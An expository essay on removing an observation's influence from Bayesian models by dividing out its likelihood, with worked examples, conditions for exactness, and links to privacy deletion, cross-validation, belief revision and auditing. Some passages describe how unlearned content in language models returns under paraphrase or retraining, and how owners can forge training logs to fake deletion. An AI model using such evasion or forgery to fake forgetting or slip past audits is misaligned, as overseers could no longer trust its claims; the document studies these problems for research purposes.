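# Knowledge that survives deleting an observation's likelihood from a Bayesian model

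## What dividing out a likelihood does and what it assumes

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that uses probabilities to express uncertainty about things nobody observes directly, such as the success rate of a treatment or which of several theories holds. A Bayesian model combines a prior, which is a probability distribution over these unknowns before the data arrive, with a likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to an observation for each possible value of the unknowns. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to a total of one, which gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after the data arrive.

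Bayesian updating multiplies the current distribution by an observation's likelihood, so dividing the posterior by that likelihood and rescaling it to a total of one should remove the observation. Under the right conditions, this operation, called likelihood division, gives exactly the posterior that the other data alone would have produced. The conditions are simple but easy to break without noticing, and when one fails, some of the observation's influence can remain in the model after its deletion.

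### The rule and where it comes from

Write θ for the unknowns, r for the removed observation and D for the retained data, meaning everything else that went into the fit. Suppose for now that r and D are independent given θ: someone who already knew θ would learn nothing about r by looking at D. With a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' rule for the full data reads

p(θ | D, r) = p(θ) × p(D | θ) × p(r | θ) / p(D, r)

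The denominator does not vary with θ and only makes the total come to one. Now divide both sides by p(r | θ). The part of the right-hand side that still depends on θ is p(θ) × p(D | θ), which is the product Bayes' rule would have formed if r had never existed. Only the scale is off, and one constant puts it right:

p(θ | D) = p(θ | D, r) × p(r | D) / p(r | θ)

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, use this identity to define exact Bayesian unlearning and explicitly state the independence assumption. They note that the identity applies directly when the unknowns are discrete. It is also fairly simple to use with a conjugate prior, which is chosen so that the posterior stays in the same family as the prior.

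The constant p(r | D) is the probability the model would have given the removed observation based on the retained data alone. There is no need to calculate it beforehand, because rescaling supplies it. The model still assigns this probability to the removed observation after the deletion.

Dividing r's likelihood out of an exact posterior gives the same result whether r arrived first, last or somewhere in the middle, because factors multiply to the same product in any order. Ordinary machine learning lacks this property. In *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of attempts to remove data from trained models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) list the incremental nature of training among the main difficulties, because the update from one data point alters the contribution of every point that follows.

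### Seven successes in ten trials

Suppose an experiment either succeeds or fails, with an unknown success rate θ between 0 and 1. The Beta distributions are the conjugate family for this problem. Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and mean a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every success rate has the same density.

Each success has likelihood θ and each failure has likelihood 1 − θ. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, seven successes and three failures give a posterior proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 8/12 or about 0.67. Dividing by θ deletes one success and leaves θ⁶(1 − θ)³, or Beta(7, 4), with a mean of 7/11 or about 0.64. An analyst who started from the same prior and saw only the other nine trials, six successes and three failures, would also get Beta(7, 4).

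Deleting an observation requires the current posterior, the observation and its likelihood. It doesn't require refitting the model or access to the other nine results.

### Normal distributions: adding and subtracting precision

The arithmetic is just as short when the unknown is a quantity on a continuous scale and an instrument measures it with normal (bell-shaped) error of known size. The convenient unit is precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose the prior for θ is normal with mean m and precision t, and the instrument's error has precision s. After a reading y, the posterior is normal with

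precision = t + s

mean = (t × m + s × y) / (t + s)

The new mean is an average of the old mean and the reading, each weighted by its precision. Deletion runs this backwards. From a posterior with mean M and precision T, taking out the reading y leaves

precision = T − s

mean = (T × M − s × y) / (T − s)

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and two readings, 2 and 4, each have precision 1. The posterior has precision 3 and mean (0 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2. Deleting the reading of 4 leaves precision 2 and mean (6 − 4) / 2 = 1. This again exactly matches the posterior from the prior and the reading of 2 alone, which has precision 1 + 1 = 2 and mean (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

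In this model, deleting a reading lowers the posterior precision by s, whatever the reading's value. Deleting a surprising reading therefore widens the posterior as much as deleting an expected one. Only the shift in the mean depends on the value.

### The exactness theorem

The derivation above is general and not limited to the two worked examples. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) gives it a more precise form, building on an argument that Arnold Zellner published in 1988. Zellner treated Bayes' rule as a way of processing information, with the prior and the likelihood as inputs and the posterior and the overall probability of the data as outputs. He measured each by its logarithm and defined a loss as the average difference between output and input. The Bayesian posterior is the only distribution that minimizes this loss.

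Montcho and colleagues set up the same accounts for deletion. The inputs are the full posterior and the probability of the full data, minus the log-likelihood of the removed observation. The outputs are a candidate distribution q for the unknowns and the probability of the retained data. In the notation used above, the loss for a candidate q is the average, taken over q, of

log q(θ) + log p(D) − log p(θ | D, r) − log p(D, r) + log p(r | θ)

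They then prove that this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the distribution obtained by dividing the full posterior by the removed likelihood and rescaling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Dividing out the likelihood therefore gives the unique minimiser, which has zero loss and is the posterior from the retained data.

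The zero loss is not very surprising, because the measure subtracts the removed log-likelihood by definition. The measure is more useful for quantifying the error of every other candidate, since it penalises deleting too much as well as too little. In the Beta example, keeping Beta(8, 4) unchanged gives a loss of about 0.025 (in natural logarithms). Resetting the model to the flat prior removes the unwanted success but also destroys the evidence from the nine other trials, giving a loss of about 2.27, roughly ninety times as large.

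The theorem assumes that the removed likelihood is positive and that the result of the division has a finite total, so that it can be rescaled. The first assumption fails if the observation completely ruled out some hypothesis. The posterior probability of that hypothesis is then zero, and deleting the observation would require dividing zero by zero. The posterior no longer contains the information needed to restore the hypothesis, so one has to return to the prior and the retained data.

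Montcho and colleagues use the same symbol for prior information before and after the deletion, so their proof also implicitly assumes that the prior stays fixed. If the removed observation helped shape that prior, the theorem remains true, but the distribution it gives still depends on a prior that the observation influenced.

The general divisor is the conditional likelihood p(r | θ, D), the probability of the removed observation r given the unknowns θ and the retained data D. The rule requires r and D to be independent given θ only when the divisor is simplified to p(r | θ).

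Similar results hold outside ordinary Bayesian inference. In *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026) prove that deletion is exact for procedures that weight candidate models by a loss function instead of a likelihood, provided the deletion uses the right weighting factor. They also stress the practical advantage that deletion requires only the data to be removed and the distribution already computed, without going back to the retained data.

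### Who wants to delete an observation

Privacy law is the most common reason for removing data from a trained model. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, and Wang and colleagues also cite privacy laws in Canada and California. They interpret these laws as requiring a company that honours a deletion request to remove the data's influence from its trained models, not just the entry in its database. The standard aim is a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. Retraining from scratch would achieve that, but it takes a lot of computation when the retained dataset is large. The same methods can also remove malicious or outdated data.

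Statisticians have been dividing out likelihoods for much longer, to test models rather than to erase data. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures how well a model predicts each observation from all the others. Doing this directly requires fitting the model separately for every observation. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe a shortcut that they credit to Gelfand, Dey and Chang in 1992. The analyst draws one large sample of values of θ from the full posterior, then leaves out an observation by weighting each draw by one divided by that observation's likelihood at the draw. If the observation was a success, a draw of θ = 0.5 gets a weight of 2 and a draw of θ = 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, so the weighted sample shifts towards lower success rates.

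The reciprocal of the average weight also gives the prediction for the missing observation. In the Beta example, the average of 1/θ under Beta(8, 4) is 11/7, and its reciprocal, 7/11, is the probability of success under Beta(7, 4). This calculation is exact, but estimating the average from a finite sample is less reliable. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (2022) and Vehtari and colleagues both warn that the weights can have infinite variance, in which case a few draws may dominate the estimate.

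A more speculative use concerns hazardous knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its core is a Bayesian posterior over theories. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the data under that theory, and the prior shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory's description. When humans run an experiment, the result is added to the data and the weights change.

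A model of this kind would learn from dangerous results as well as harmless ones, and the proposal lists bioweapon design as a possible misuse. It suggests a guardrail that withholds a reply when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a later formal version, in which the predictor's target is a prior conditioned on a fixed dataset and a deployment layer can withhold an answer. Withholding an answer does not change the posterior. But if a system's beliefs really are a prior multiplied by likelihoods, a developer could also consider removing the hazardous result from the posterior itself. Dividing out the result's likelihood is the obvious way to do this, though it would be imperfect in a real system because both proposals rely on neural networks that only approximate the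 posterior.

### Four conditions

Whether likelihood division delivers what any of these users want depends on four conditions.

1. Nobody used the removed observation to choose the prior, the structure of the model or a hyperparameter (a setting of the prior or the fitting procedure, such as the prior's spread). Division takes out one factor and leaves the rest of the product alone. What it can return is the fixed-choice posterior, in which every modelling choice stays as it was when the observation was present. Repeating the whole analysis without the observation, choices included, gives the full-rerun posterior, and any difference between that and what division returns is residual influence. Suppose the analyst had looked at the seven successes and three failures and only then settled on Beta(4, 2) as a sensible prior. Deleting all ten trials would return Beta(4, 2), which favours success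 with no data left to justify it.

2. The divisor is the factor that went in. If the records wrongly list a failure as a success, dividing by θ gives Beta(7, 4) when the right answer is Beta(8, 3), and nothing in the output looks amiss. Sometimes the arithmetic does give the error away: removing eight successes from a posterior that contains seven leaves θ⁻¹(1 − θ)³, which has an infinite total and cannot be a probability distribution. The condition also fails when the analyst raised the likelihood to some power before using it and then divides by the plain version, or when the posterior in hand is only an approximation.

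3. The observation is independent of the retained data given the unknowns, or else the analyst divides by the conditional likelihood factor. Repeated readings from one faulty instrument and several reports of a single event are ordinary ways for independence to fail.

4. The goal is the posterior from the retained data, and not ignorance of the result. After the deletion in the Beta example, the model gives a probability of 7/11 to a success on the very trial that was removed. For a cross-validator that number is the whole point of the exercise, and a privacy officer has the model that retraining would have produced. A developer who wanted the system not to know how a dangerous experiment turned out may have gained very little.

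## Removing an observation's influence versus removing what it tells you

The privacy officer wants a model that doesn't depend on the observation, while the developer wants one that gives no clue to the observation's result. It is unclear whether the privacy officer's request also covers the choices the analyst made while looking at the data.

### Three goals

The narrowest goal is to recover the fixed-choice posterior. Dividing the posterior by the observation's likelihood recovers it whenever the posterior is exact and the likelihood is the same factor that was originally multiplied in, regardless of how the analyst chose the prior.

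Deleting the likelihood also gives the full-rerun posterior only if the analyst would have made the same choices without the removed observation. A prior fixed before the data arrived meets this condition, but a prior whose spread the analyst estimated from all the data generally does not, and neither does a hypothesis someone invented to explain the result.

Making a model ignorant of a result is a different goal from removing the result's influence, because it concerns what the model predicts, not where the prediction came from. The test compares the model's predictive distribution for the removed result with a baseline, such as its prediction before conditioning on any data. Dividing out the result's likelihood achieves ignorance only if the retained data and the modelling choices provide no information about the result beyond that baseline.

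Suppose an experiment gives 95 successes in 100 trials, and the analyst had committed to a flat prior in advance. The posterior is Beta(96, 6). Dividing out the likelihood of one success gives Beta(95, 6), which is the posterior an analyst with only the other 99 trials would have, so division gives both the fixed-choice and the full-rerun posterior exactly. The model still gives success on the removed trial a probability of 95/101, or about 0.94, which is roughly what it was before the deletion.

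A procedure can just as easily reach ignorance but miss the other two goals. Resetting the model to the flat prior returns the prediction to one half, but it also discards everything learned from the other 99 trials. Formal definitions of unlearning have a similar gap. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) points out that a procedure could satisfy them by returning the same distribution for every input, even though it would be useless.

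### Measuring distance from the rerun

The natural measure of residual influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what a deletion procedure returns and the posterior it should have returned. Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, turn this into a standard for deletion. Let S be the full dataset, S′ any part of it that someone wants deleted, and p_S the distribution inferred from S. A deletion algorithm A performs ε-knowledge removal if

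KL( A(p_S, S′) ‖ p_{S−S′} ) ≤ ε

where p_{S−S′} is the distribution that the same inference would have produced from the retained data. A smaller ε means a better deletion, and zero means an exact one.

Fu and colleagues' own algorithm works on posteriors represented by many random draws. It moves every draw by the same amount, which it estimates from the deleted data's influence on the fit. In the normal example from the previous section, the posterior had mean 2 and precision 3, and deleting the reading of 4 should leave mean 1 and precision 2. Leaving the posterior unchanged gives a divergence of 1.04 (in natural logarithms) from that correct result. Their formula moves the mean to 4/3 and cuts the divergence to 0.15. Dividing out the reading's likelihood would cut it to zero, but even a perfect shift, to a mean of 1, would leave 0.036, because shifting a distribution can't widen it. Fu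 and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The definition doesn't specify what "the same inference" includes. Fu and colleagues write the prior and the likelihood as given, so their reference is the fixed-choice posterior unless someone also reruns the choices. If the analyst who chose the Beta(4, 2) prior after seeing ten trials deletes them all, the divergence is zero with the prior held fixed. But if the analyst would have used a flat prior without those trials, the divergence from the full-rerun posterior is 0.36. The model still gives each deleted trial a two-thirds chance of success.

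### Measuring what the model still predicts

The log predictive density of the removed result, before and after the deletion, is the useful measure of ignorance of that result. It is the logarithm of the removed observation's average likelihood over the model's current distribution for the unknowns. When the observation is a success or a failure, this average is the probability the model would give to the same outcome on a fresh run of that trial. The table shows what happens when an analyst with a flat prior deletes one success.

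| Full data | Probability of success before deletion | After deletion | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 10 trials | 0.167 | 0.091 | −0.606 |
| 7 successes in 10 trials | 0.667 | 0.636 | −0.047 |
| 95 successes in 100 trials | 0.941 | 0.941 | −0.0006 |

The pattern has a simple explanation. The full posterior is the retained-data posterior with each value of θ reweighted by the removed likelihood, p(r | θ). Averaging p(r | θ) over the full posterior therefore gives the average of its square divided by its plain average, with both averages taken over the retained-data posterior. It follows that

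(probability before) / (probability after) = 1 + variance / mean²

where the variance and mean are those of p(r | θ) under the retained-data posterior. The ratio is never below one, so an exact deletion never makes the removed result look more likely. The size of the drop depends on how unsettled the retained data leave the question. If they have nearly settled it, the variance is close to zero and the deletion changes almost nothing.

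Vitaly Feldman's memorization score is a closely related measure for trained classifiers. As *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the score is the probability that a model trained with an example gives it the recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because a model would not predict "chair" without having been trained on that label. An ordinary picture of a cat scores low. Deleting the mislabelled picture therefore removes nearly all of the model's information about its label, while deleting the ordinary one removes very little.

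One might think of combining the two measures and asking a deletion procedure to make the removed data improbable while staying close to the original model. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, analyse an objective of this form, which comes from the variational unlearning of Nguyen, Low and Jaillet. For a candidate distribution q, the objective adds the average log-likelihood of the removed data under q to the divergence of q from the full posterior. They remark that the log-likelihood term should be small for effective unlearning. But with an exact full posterior, Bayes' rule turns the sum into

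KL( q ‖ p(θ | D) ) + log p(r | D)

The second term is the log predictive density of the removed result given the retained data. It doesn't contain q, so minimising the objective doesn't change it. In the example with seven successes, it is log(7/11), or about −0.45. To make the model give the removed success a lower probability, a developer has to move away from the retained-data posterior, and so lose some of the information from the other trials.

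A lower probability for the actual outcome is not always better, either. A model that gives the actual outcome of a yes-or-no experiment a probability of 0.01 still reveals it, because anyone who knows about the deletion can reverse the prediction. Deletion itself can also reveal the result. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the well-known "differencing attack", in which someone compares a system's output before and after a deletion. An observer who sees Beta(8, 4) become Beta(7, 4) knows that the deleted trial was a success, even though the deletion was exact.

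### Old evidence and the missing counterfactual

Philosophers of science came to the full-rerun question through a different problem. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians have trouble explaining how evidence that scientists already know can support a theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's point of closest approach to the Sun advances faster than Newtonian theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the discrepancy, and physicists took this as strong support for it. But someone already certain of the evidence gives it probability one under every theory. Bayes' rule then multiplies each theory's probability by one, so the evidence supports none of them. Likelihood division would fail too, since it would only divide by one.

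Colin Howson answered, in papers from the 1980s onwards, that the relevant probabilities are counterfactual. One should ask how probable a person would find the theory if their background knowledge lacked the evidence, and how much the evidence would then raise that probability. Likelihood division does this calculation, provided the analyst has kept the original likelihoods. Suppose a theory now has odds of 3 to 4, and the evidence had a probability of 0.9 under the theory and 0.3 under its rivals. Dividing the odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 1 to 4, so the evidence raised the theory's probability from 0.20 to 0.43.

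The main objection is that the counterfactual may have no definite value. If nobody had noticed Mercury's anomaly, physicists might have had more confidence in Newton, or worked on different problems. Einstein tested his ideas against the anomaly while developing the theory, so it isn't clear which version of general relativity those physicists would be judging.

Division always returns a number, but I think it only moves most of the difficulty raised by the objection to the full-rerun question. The number is the answer to the fixed-choice question, in which the list of theories and their priors stay as they are. The full-rerun posterior is as indefinite as Howson's counterfactual whenever nobody can say what the analyst would have chosen. If the analyst with the Beta(4, 2) prior might otherwise have picked either the flat prior or Beta(2, 2), the residual influence is either 0.36 or 0.30,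 and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

Computer scientists avoid this problem by making the procedure part of the definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as producing the same distribution over models that a specified training procedure would produce from the retained data. A rerun repeats the hyperparameter search if the procedure includes it, but keeps any hyperparameters that an engineer chose by hand beforehand. A full-rerun posterior is therefore defined only as precisely as the written procedure for making these choices.

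### Belief contraction

Ignorance of the result is related to the philosophical problem of how a reasoner should give up a belief, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson studied in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). They represented the reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its own logical consequences. Contracting the set by a sentence means shrinking it until it no longer entails that sentence, unless the sentence is a logical truth, which every such set entails.

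Deleting the sentence is often not enough. Suppose a chemist believes that a compound is stable, that the synthesis works if the compound is stable, and that the synthesis works. If the chemist deletes only the last belief, the other two still entail it. The chemist has to give up one of them as well, and logic doesn't determine which. The 1985 theory takes the largest subsets of the beliefs that don't entail the unwanted sentence, uses a selection function to choose the preferred ones, and keeps the beliefs that those subsets share.

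Sven Ove Hansson, whose *A Textbook of Belief Dynamics* (1999) covers this work, also studied contraction on belief bases. A belief base lists the sentences a person holds in their own right, without all their consequences. It is the closer match for a Bayesian model, whose posterior is a product of a prior and separate likelihood factors. Likelihood division removes one factor and leaves any conclusion that the other factors still support. The counterpart of contraction would be to bring the prediction down to even odds. In the example with 95 successes, this would mean deleting 90 of them, which discards 89 good observations to hide one.

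Deleting an observation can also add beliefs, which contraction never does. Deleting one of the three failures in the ten-trial example raises the probability of success from 0.67 to 0.73, so a person who counts anything above 0.7 as a belief would gain one. The 1985 theory also includes a "recovery" postulate, under which contracting by a sentence and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. Likelihood division has this property, since multiplying the factor back in restores the posterior exactly. Hansson argued that recovery is wrong for belief in general. In his example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. If a reliable source later says that she did have a child, recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, even though only the novel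 supports them.

### Which goal is the right one

Cohen and colleagues note that work on machine unlearning often treats a model retrained without the deleted data as the ideal. A good argument for this ideal is that a person who withdraws their medical record has a claim over that record's effect on the model, but no obvious claim over what thousands of other records show. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still predict the deleted examples correctly because it generalises from the rest, and a model should then do the same after a faithful deletion.

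A rerun also suits the removal of bad data. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022) consider phishing-website detectors trained on labels that may be wrong by accident or because an attacker planted them. The operator wants to undo a false label's effect on the detector, but has no reason to suppress that label if reliable data also support it.

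Even for privacy, though, a rerun is an imperfect goal, because Cohen and colleagues show that it can expose people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose five people contribute the numbers 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a service publishes the median, 50, taking the lower of the two middle values when the count is even. When the person with 70 withdraws, a perfect rerun publishes 40 and reveals another contributor's number. Cohen and colleagues construct a more elaborate task in which someone who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time.

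Hazard control requires more than removing a report's influence. A model faithfully retrained without one report of a successful toxin synthesis is still dangerous if the retained papers already show how to make the toxin. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing the report's influence "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but reverse the terminology, reserving "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model. Both groups agree that the two goals coincide only in special cases. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, this requires the deleted examples to include every training example of the unwanted behaviour.

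Removing content also requires deciding where that content ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must unlearn that Paris is the capital of France may still output that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If it may, and it also contains the fact that the tower is in Paris, the removed fact follows immediately. The chemist example raises the same problem, and Yoon and colleagues treat the answer as a matter of policy. They also warn that a language model's failure to give an answer doesn't show that the content is gone, because paraphrasing the question, asking it in another language or lightly retraining the model often brings the answer back.

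For hazardous knowledge, the developer's goal of removing the content seems right to me, because an exact rerun that still predicts the dangerous result provides no protection. An advocate of reruns might object that content removal also destroys sound evidence that nobody asked to withdraw, and that loss is real. Likelihood division can be part of a hazard-control method only when the deleted result was nearly the model's only source for what it showed.

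### Why a finished model cannot prove that it has forgotten

The finished model is poor evidence to an outsider that its owner has reached either goal, because different histories can produce the same posterior. Beta(7, 4) could come from a flat prior with six successes and three failures, from the same prior with seven successes and three failures after the analyst deleted one success, or from a Beta(4, 2) prior with three successes and two failures. A dishonest owner who was asked to delete Alice's success from Beta(8, 4) could leave the model unchanged and claim that all seven successes had come from other people.

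Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make this argument for neural networks. Each training step usually takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters by the average of the changes computed from each example. Different batches can produce nearly the same average, so an owner can replace each batch in the training log that contains the unwanted example with one that doesn't, and leave the recorded parameters unchanged. This substitution, which they call forging, makes it appear that the owner never used the example. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for an algorithm, and that the only claim an owner can have audited is that they ran a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny.

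Several replies dispute how practical forging is. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in forged logs with the small numerical differences that arise when an honest verifier repeats a calculation on other hardware. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful verifier would catch them. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove under smoothness assumptions that suitable replacement data are extremely rare. The volume of possible replacements shrinks as a power of the permitted error, and the exponent grows with the dimension of the data. A forger would therefore need very unusual examples, which statistical tests on the claimed batches could detect.

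These are good reasons to trust a detailed log more than Thudi and colleagues did, but the tests need the log and the batches, so they can't be run on the finished model alone. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) still accepts that different datasets can produce the same sequence of parameters. *zkUnlearner* (2025) checks the process using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes replacing them with a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a method that is both accurate and widely applicable.

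An auditor with access to the algorithms can at least catch failures. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, 2026) repeatedly train a model on a random half of some candidate batches, delete that half, and try to guess from the resulting model which batches it had seen. Guessing better than chance gives a lower bound on a leakage parameter, also written ε. The probability of any outcome after deletion can differ by a factor of at most e^ε from its probability for a model that never saw the data. The bounds were very small for methods with mathematical guarantees but often above 50 for methods without them, which means a factor of more than 10²¹. A small bound doesn't prove that a deletion worked, since a better guessing method might find more leakage.

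A simple Bayesian model is easier to audit than a neural network. An auditor with the prior, the likelihood and a trustworthy copy of the retained data can recompute the fixed-choice posterior and compare it with the reported one. But the auditor can't tell from the recomputation whether the analyst would have chosen the same prior without the removed observation. Checking that requires a record of how the analyst chose the prior, ideally one that predates the result.

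## Hyperparameters estimated with the removed observation

If an analyst chose a prior by a fixed rule, an auditor with the retained data can rerun the rule to find the prior the analyst would have chosen without the removed observation. Such rules are common because few people know in advance how wide a prior should be or how strong a penalty to apply. (The next section covers choices made by judgement, which leave no rule to rerun.) The two usual rules are empirical Bayes and cross-validation.

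Empirical Bayes picks the hyperparameter λ under which the model gives the whole dataset the highest probability, averaged over the unknowns. This probability is called the marginal likelihood:

m(data | λ) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ | λ) dθ

The analyst then uses the prior with that λ as if it had been chosen before seeing the data. In cross-validation, the analyst instead holds back part of the data, fits the model to the rest with each candidate value of λ, and scores the predictions for the part held back. The analyst repeats this until every observation has been held back, then keeps the candidate with the best total score.

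Empirical Bayes and leave-one-out cross-validation both favour the λ that best predicts each observation from other observations. Cross-validation uses all the others, while empirical Bayes uses only the earlier ones, because the log marginal likelihood is a sum of prediction scores, one for each observation given those before it (Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone, 2026, *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*).

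Either way, the observation r enters the model twice. Writing λ̂(D, r) for the chosen value,

p(θ | D, r) ∝ p(θ | λ̂(D, r)) × p(D | θ) × p(r | θ)

Likelihood division cancels the last factor. It leaves the first one alone, and r is still inside it.

### Five readings and one prior variance

Suppose a laboratory measures five substances once each and gets 0.5, −1, 0.8, −0.6 and 5. Each measurement has normal error with variance 1, and each substance has its own true value, drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and unknown variance A. The measurements therefore have mean 0 and variance 1 + A, so the mean of their squares estimates 1 + A. The laboratory subtracts 1 to estimate A, and uses 0 if the result is negative. This estimate maximises the marginal likelihood.

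The squares add up to 27.25 and average 5.45, so the estimate of A is 4.45. The posterior mean of each true value is its reading multiplied by A / (1 + A), which is 0.817 here. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every reading towards the prior mean. The reading of 0.8 becomes an estimate of 0.65.

Deleting the 5 by likelihood division returns the fifth true value to its prior, a normal distribution with variance 4.45. The other four posteriors don't change, because the deleted likelihood involves only the fifth true value. A rerun does change them, because it estimates A again from the four remaining readings. Their squares average 0.5625, and subtracting 1 gives −0.4375, so the rule sets A to 0. The shrinkage factor is then 0 as well, so the estimate for the 0.8 reading falls from 0.65 to 0, and the other three estimates also become 0.

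The residual influence is infinite by the Kullback–Leibler measure, because the full-rerun posterior puts all its probability on a single point. Comparing predictive distributions for the removed observation is more useful. The probability of a reading at least as far from zero as the removed one is 3.2% after likelihood division and about one in 1.7 million after a full rerun.

The truncation at 0 makes this an extreme case. Deleting the −1 instead would raise the estimate of A from 4.45 to 5.56 and the shrinkage factor from 0.817 to 0.848, a much smaller but nonzero residue.

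The old estimate also gives the deleted reading away. Anyone who holds it, along with the count and the other four readings, can calculate

5 × 5.45 − 2.25 = 25

and conclude that the deleted reading was 5 or −5. The rule uses only squares, so it hides the sign. A truncated estimate reveals less. If A had come out as 0 from five readings, the same person would know only that the squares added up to at most 5, and so that the deleted reading was no further from zero than 1.66.

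### Constants from preprocessing

Many analysts rescale their data before fitting a model, usually by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. These two constants rarely appear in a description of the model, but they are estimated from the data, just as λ̂ is.

The five readings have a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 2.14, so the reading of 0.8 standardises to −0.07, just below average. Without the 5, the mean is −0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the same reading standardises to 1.17, well above average. Dividing out the likelihood of the 5 leaves it at −0.07. The stored mean also reveals more than A did, because it gives the sign of the deleted reading. The five readings add up to 5 × 0.94 = 4.7 and the other four add up to −0.3, so the deleted one must have been 5.

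The rescaling constants are easy to update, since the mean and standard deviation need only the count, the sum and the sum of squares. But new constants change every retained value, and so every retained likelihood factor, which means the analyst has to refit the model. Rescaling by constants from outside the dataset, such as the known range of an instrument, is simpler.

Some priors are set directly from the spread of the data. Zellner's g-prior, a popular prior for regression, sets the variance of a slope in proportion to 1 / Σ(x − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of the predictor values x. With x values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the sum is 50. If the person with x = 10 withdraws, the sum falls to 5 and the prior variance should be ten times as large, but dividing out the likelihood of that person's outcome leaves the prior variance unchanged.

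### A penalty chosen by cross-validation

A penalised estimator returns the single value of θ that minimises the average loss on the data plus λ times a penalty, such as θ². Cross-validation usually sets λ, the strength of the penalty. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, study fast ways to delete data from such estimators. Their method approximately corrects the fitted value, then adds random noise to hide the remaining error. They prove a guarantee for this method at a fixed λ, but show by example (Proposition 1) that it can fail when cross-validation has chosen λ.

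An example dataset has nine points at −0.1 and one at 10. The loss is half the squared distance between a point and the estimate. The penalty strength is either 0, which makes the estimate the plain mean, or infinite, which forces the estimate to 0. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives the following results.

- With an infinite penalty, the prediction is always 0 and the average loss is 5.00.
- With no penalty, holding back one of the nine leaves a mean of 1.02, which the point at 10 has pulled far from the other points. Holding back the 10 leaves a mean of −0.1, which is a poor prediction of 10. The average loss is 5.67.

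Cross-validation therefore selects the infinite penalty, and the estimate is 0. The user whose value is 10 then asks for deletion. If the penalty stays infinite, the estimate stays at 0. Rerunning cross-validation on the nine identical points removes the penalty, because the unpenalised mean predicts each of them perfectly, and the estimate becomes −0.1.

The gap is 0.1, or 1/n for n data points. The printed proposition gives it as o(1/n), meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, but the example in the proof gives exactly 1/n. For a single deletion, the noise that the method adds shrinks like 1/n², so as n grows, the noise becomes far too small to hide the gap.

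A penalty of λθ² acts as a normal prior centred on 0, with a variance that falls as λ rises. An infinite penalty puts all the prior probability at 0, so the posterior is also entirely at 0. Dividing out an observation's positive likelihood changes only the weight at that point, and normalizing restores it to 1. An exact refit with the penalty held at infinity would also return 0, so the deletion method's approximation does not cause this result.

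The proposition is about penalised estimators, not full posteriors, and the example is artificial, with only two extreme penalties to choose from. It shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how large the gap usually is. Suriyakumar and Wilson's tests on real image and drug-dosage data measured running time and test accuracy, not this gap. Papernot and Steinke (2021) give a second artificial example in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*. They trained a classifier on 40 points and tuned the weight it gave to misclassified examples, then added eight outliers to one class and tuned it again. With the outliers, accuracy peaked at a weight of about 8, whereas without them raising the weight only reduced accuracy. Someone who saw only the chosen weight could therefore guess whether the outliers had been in the data.

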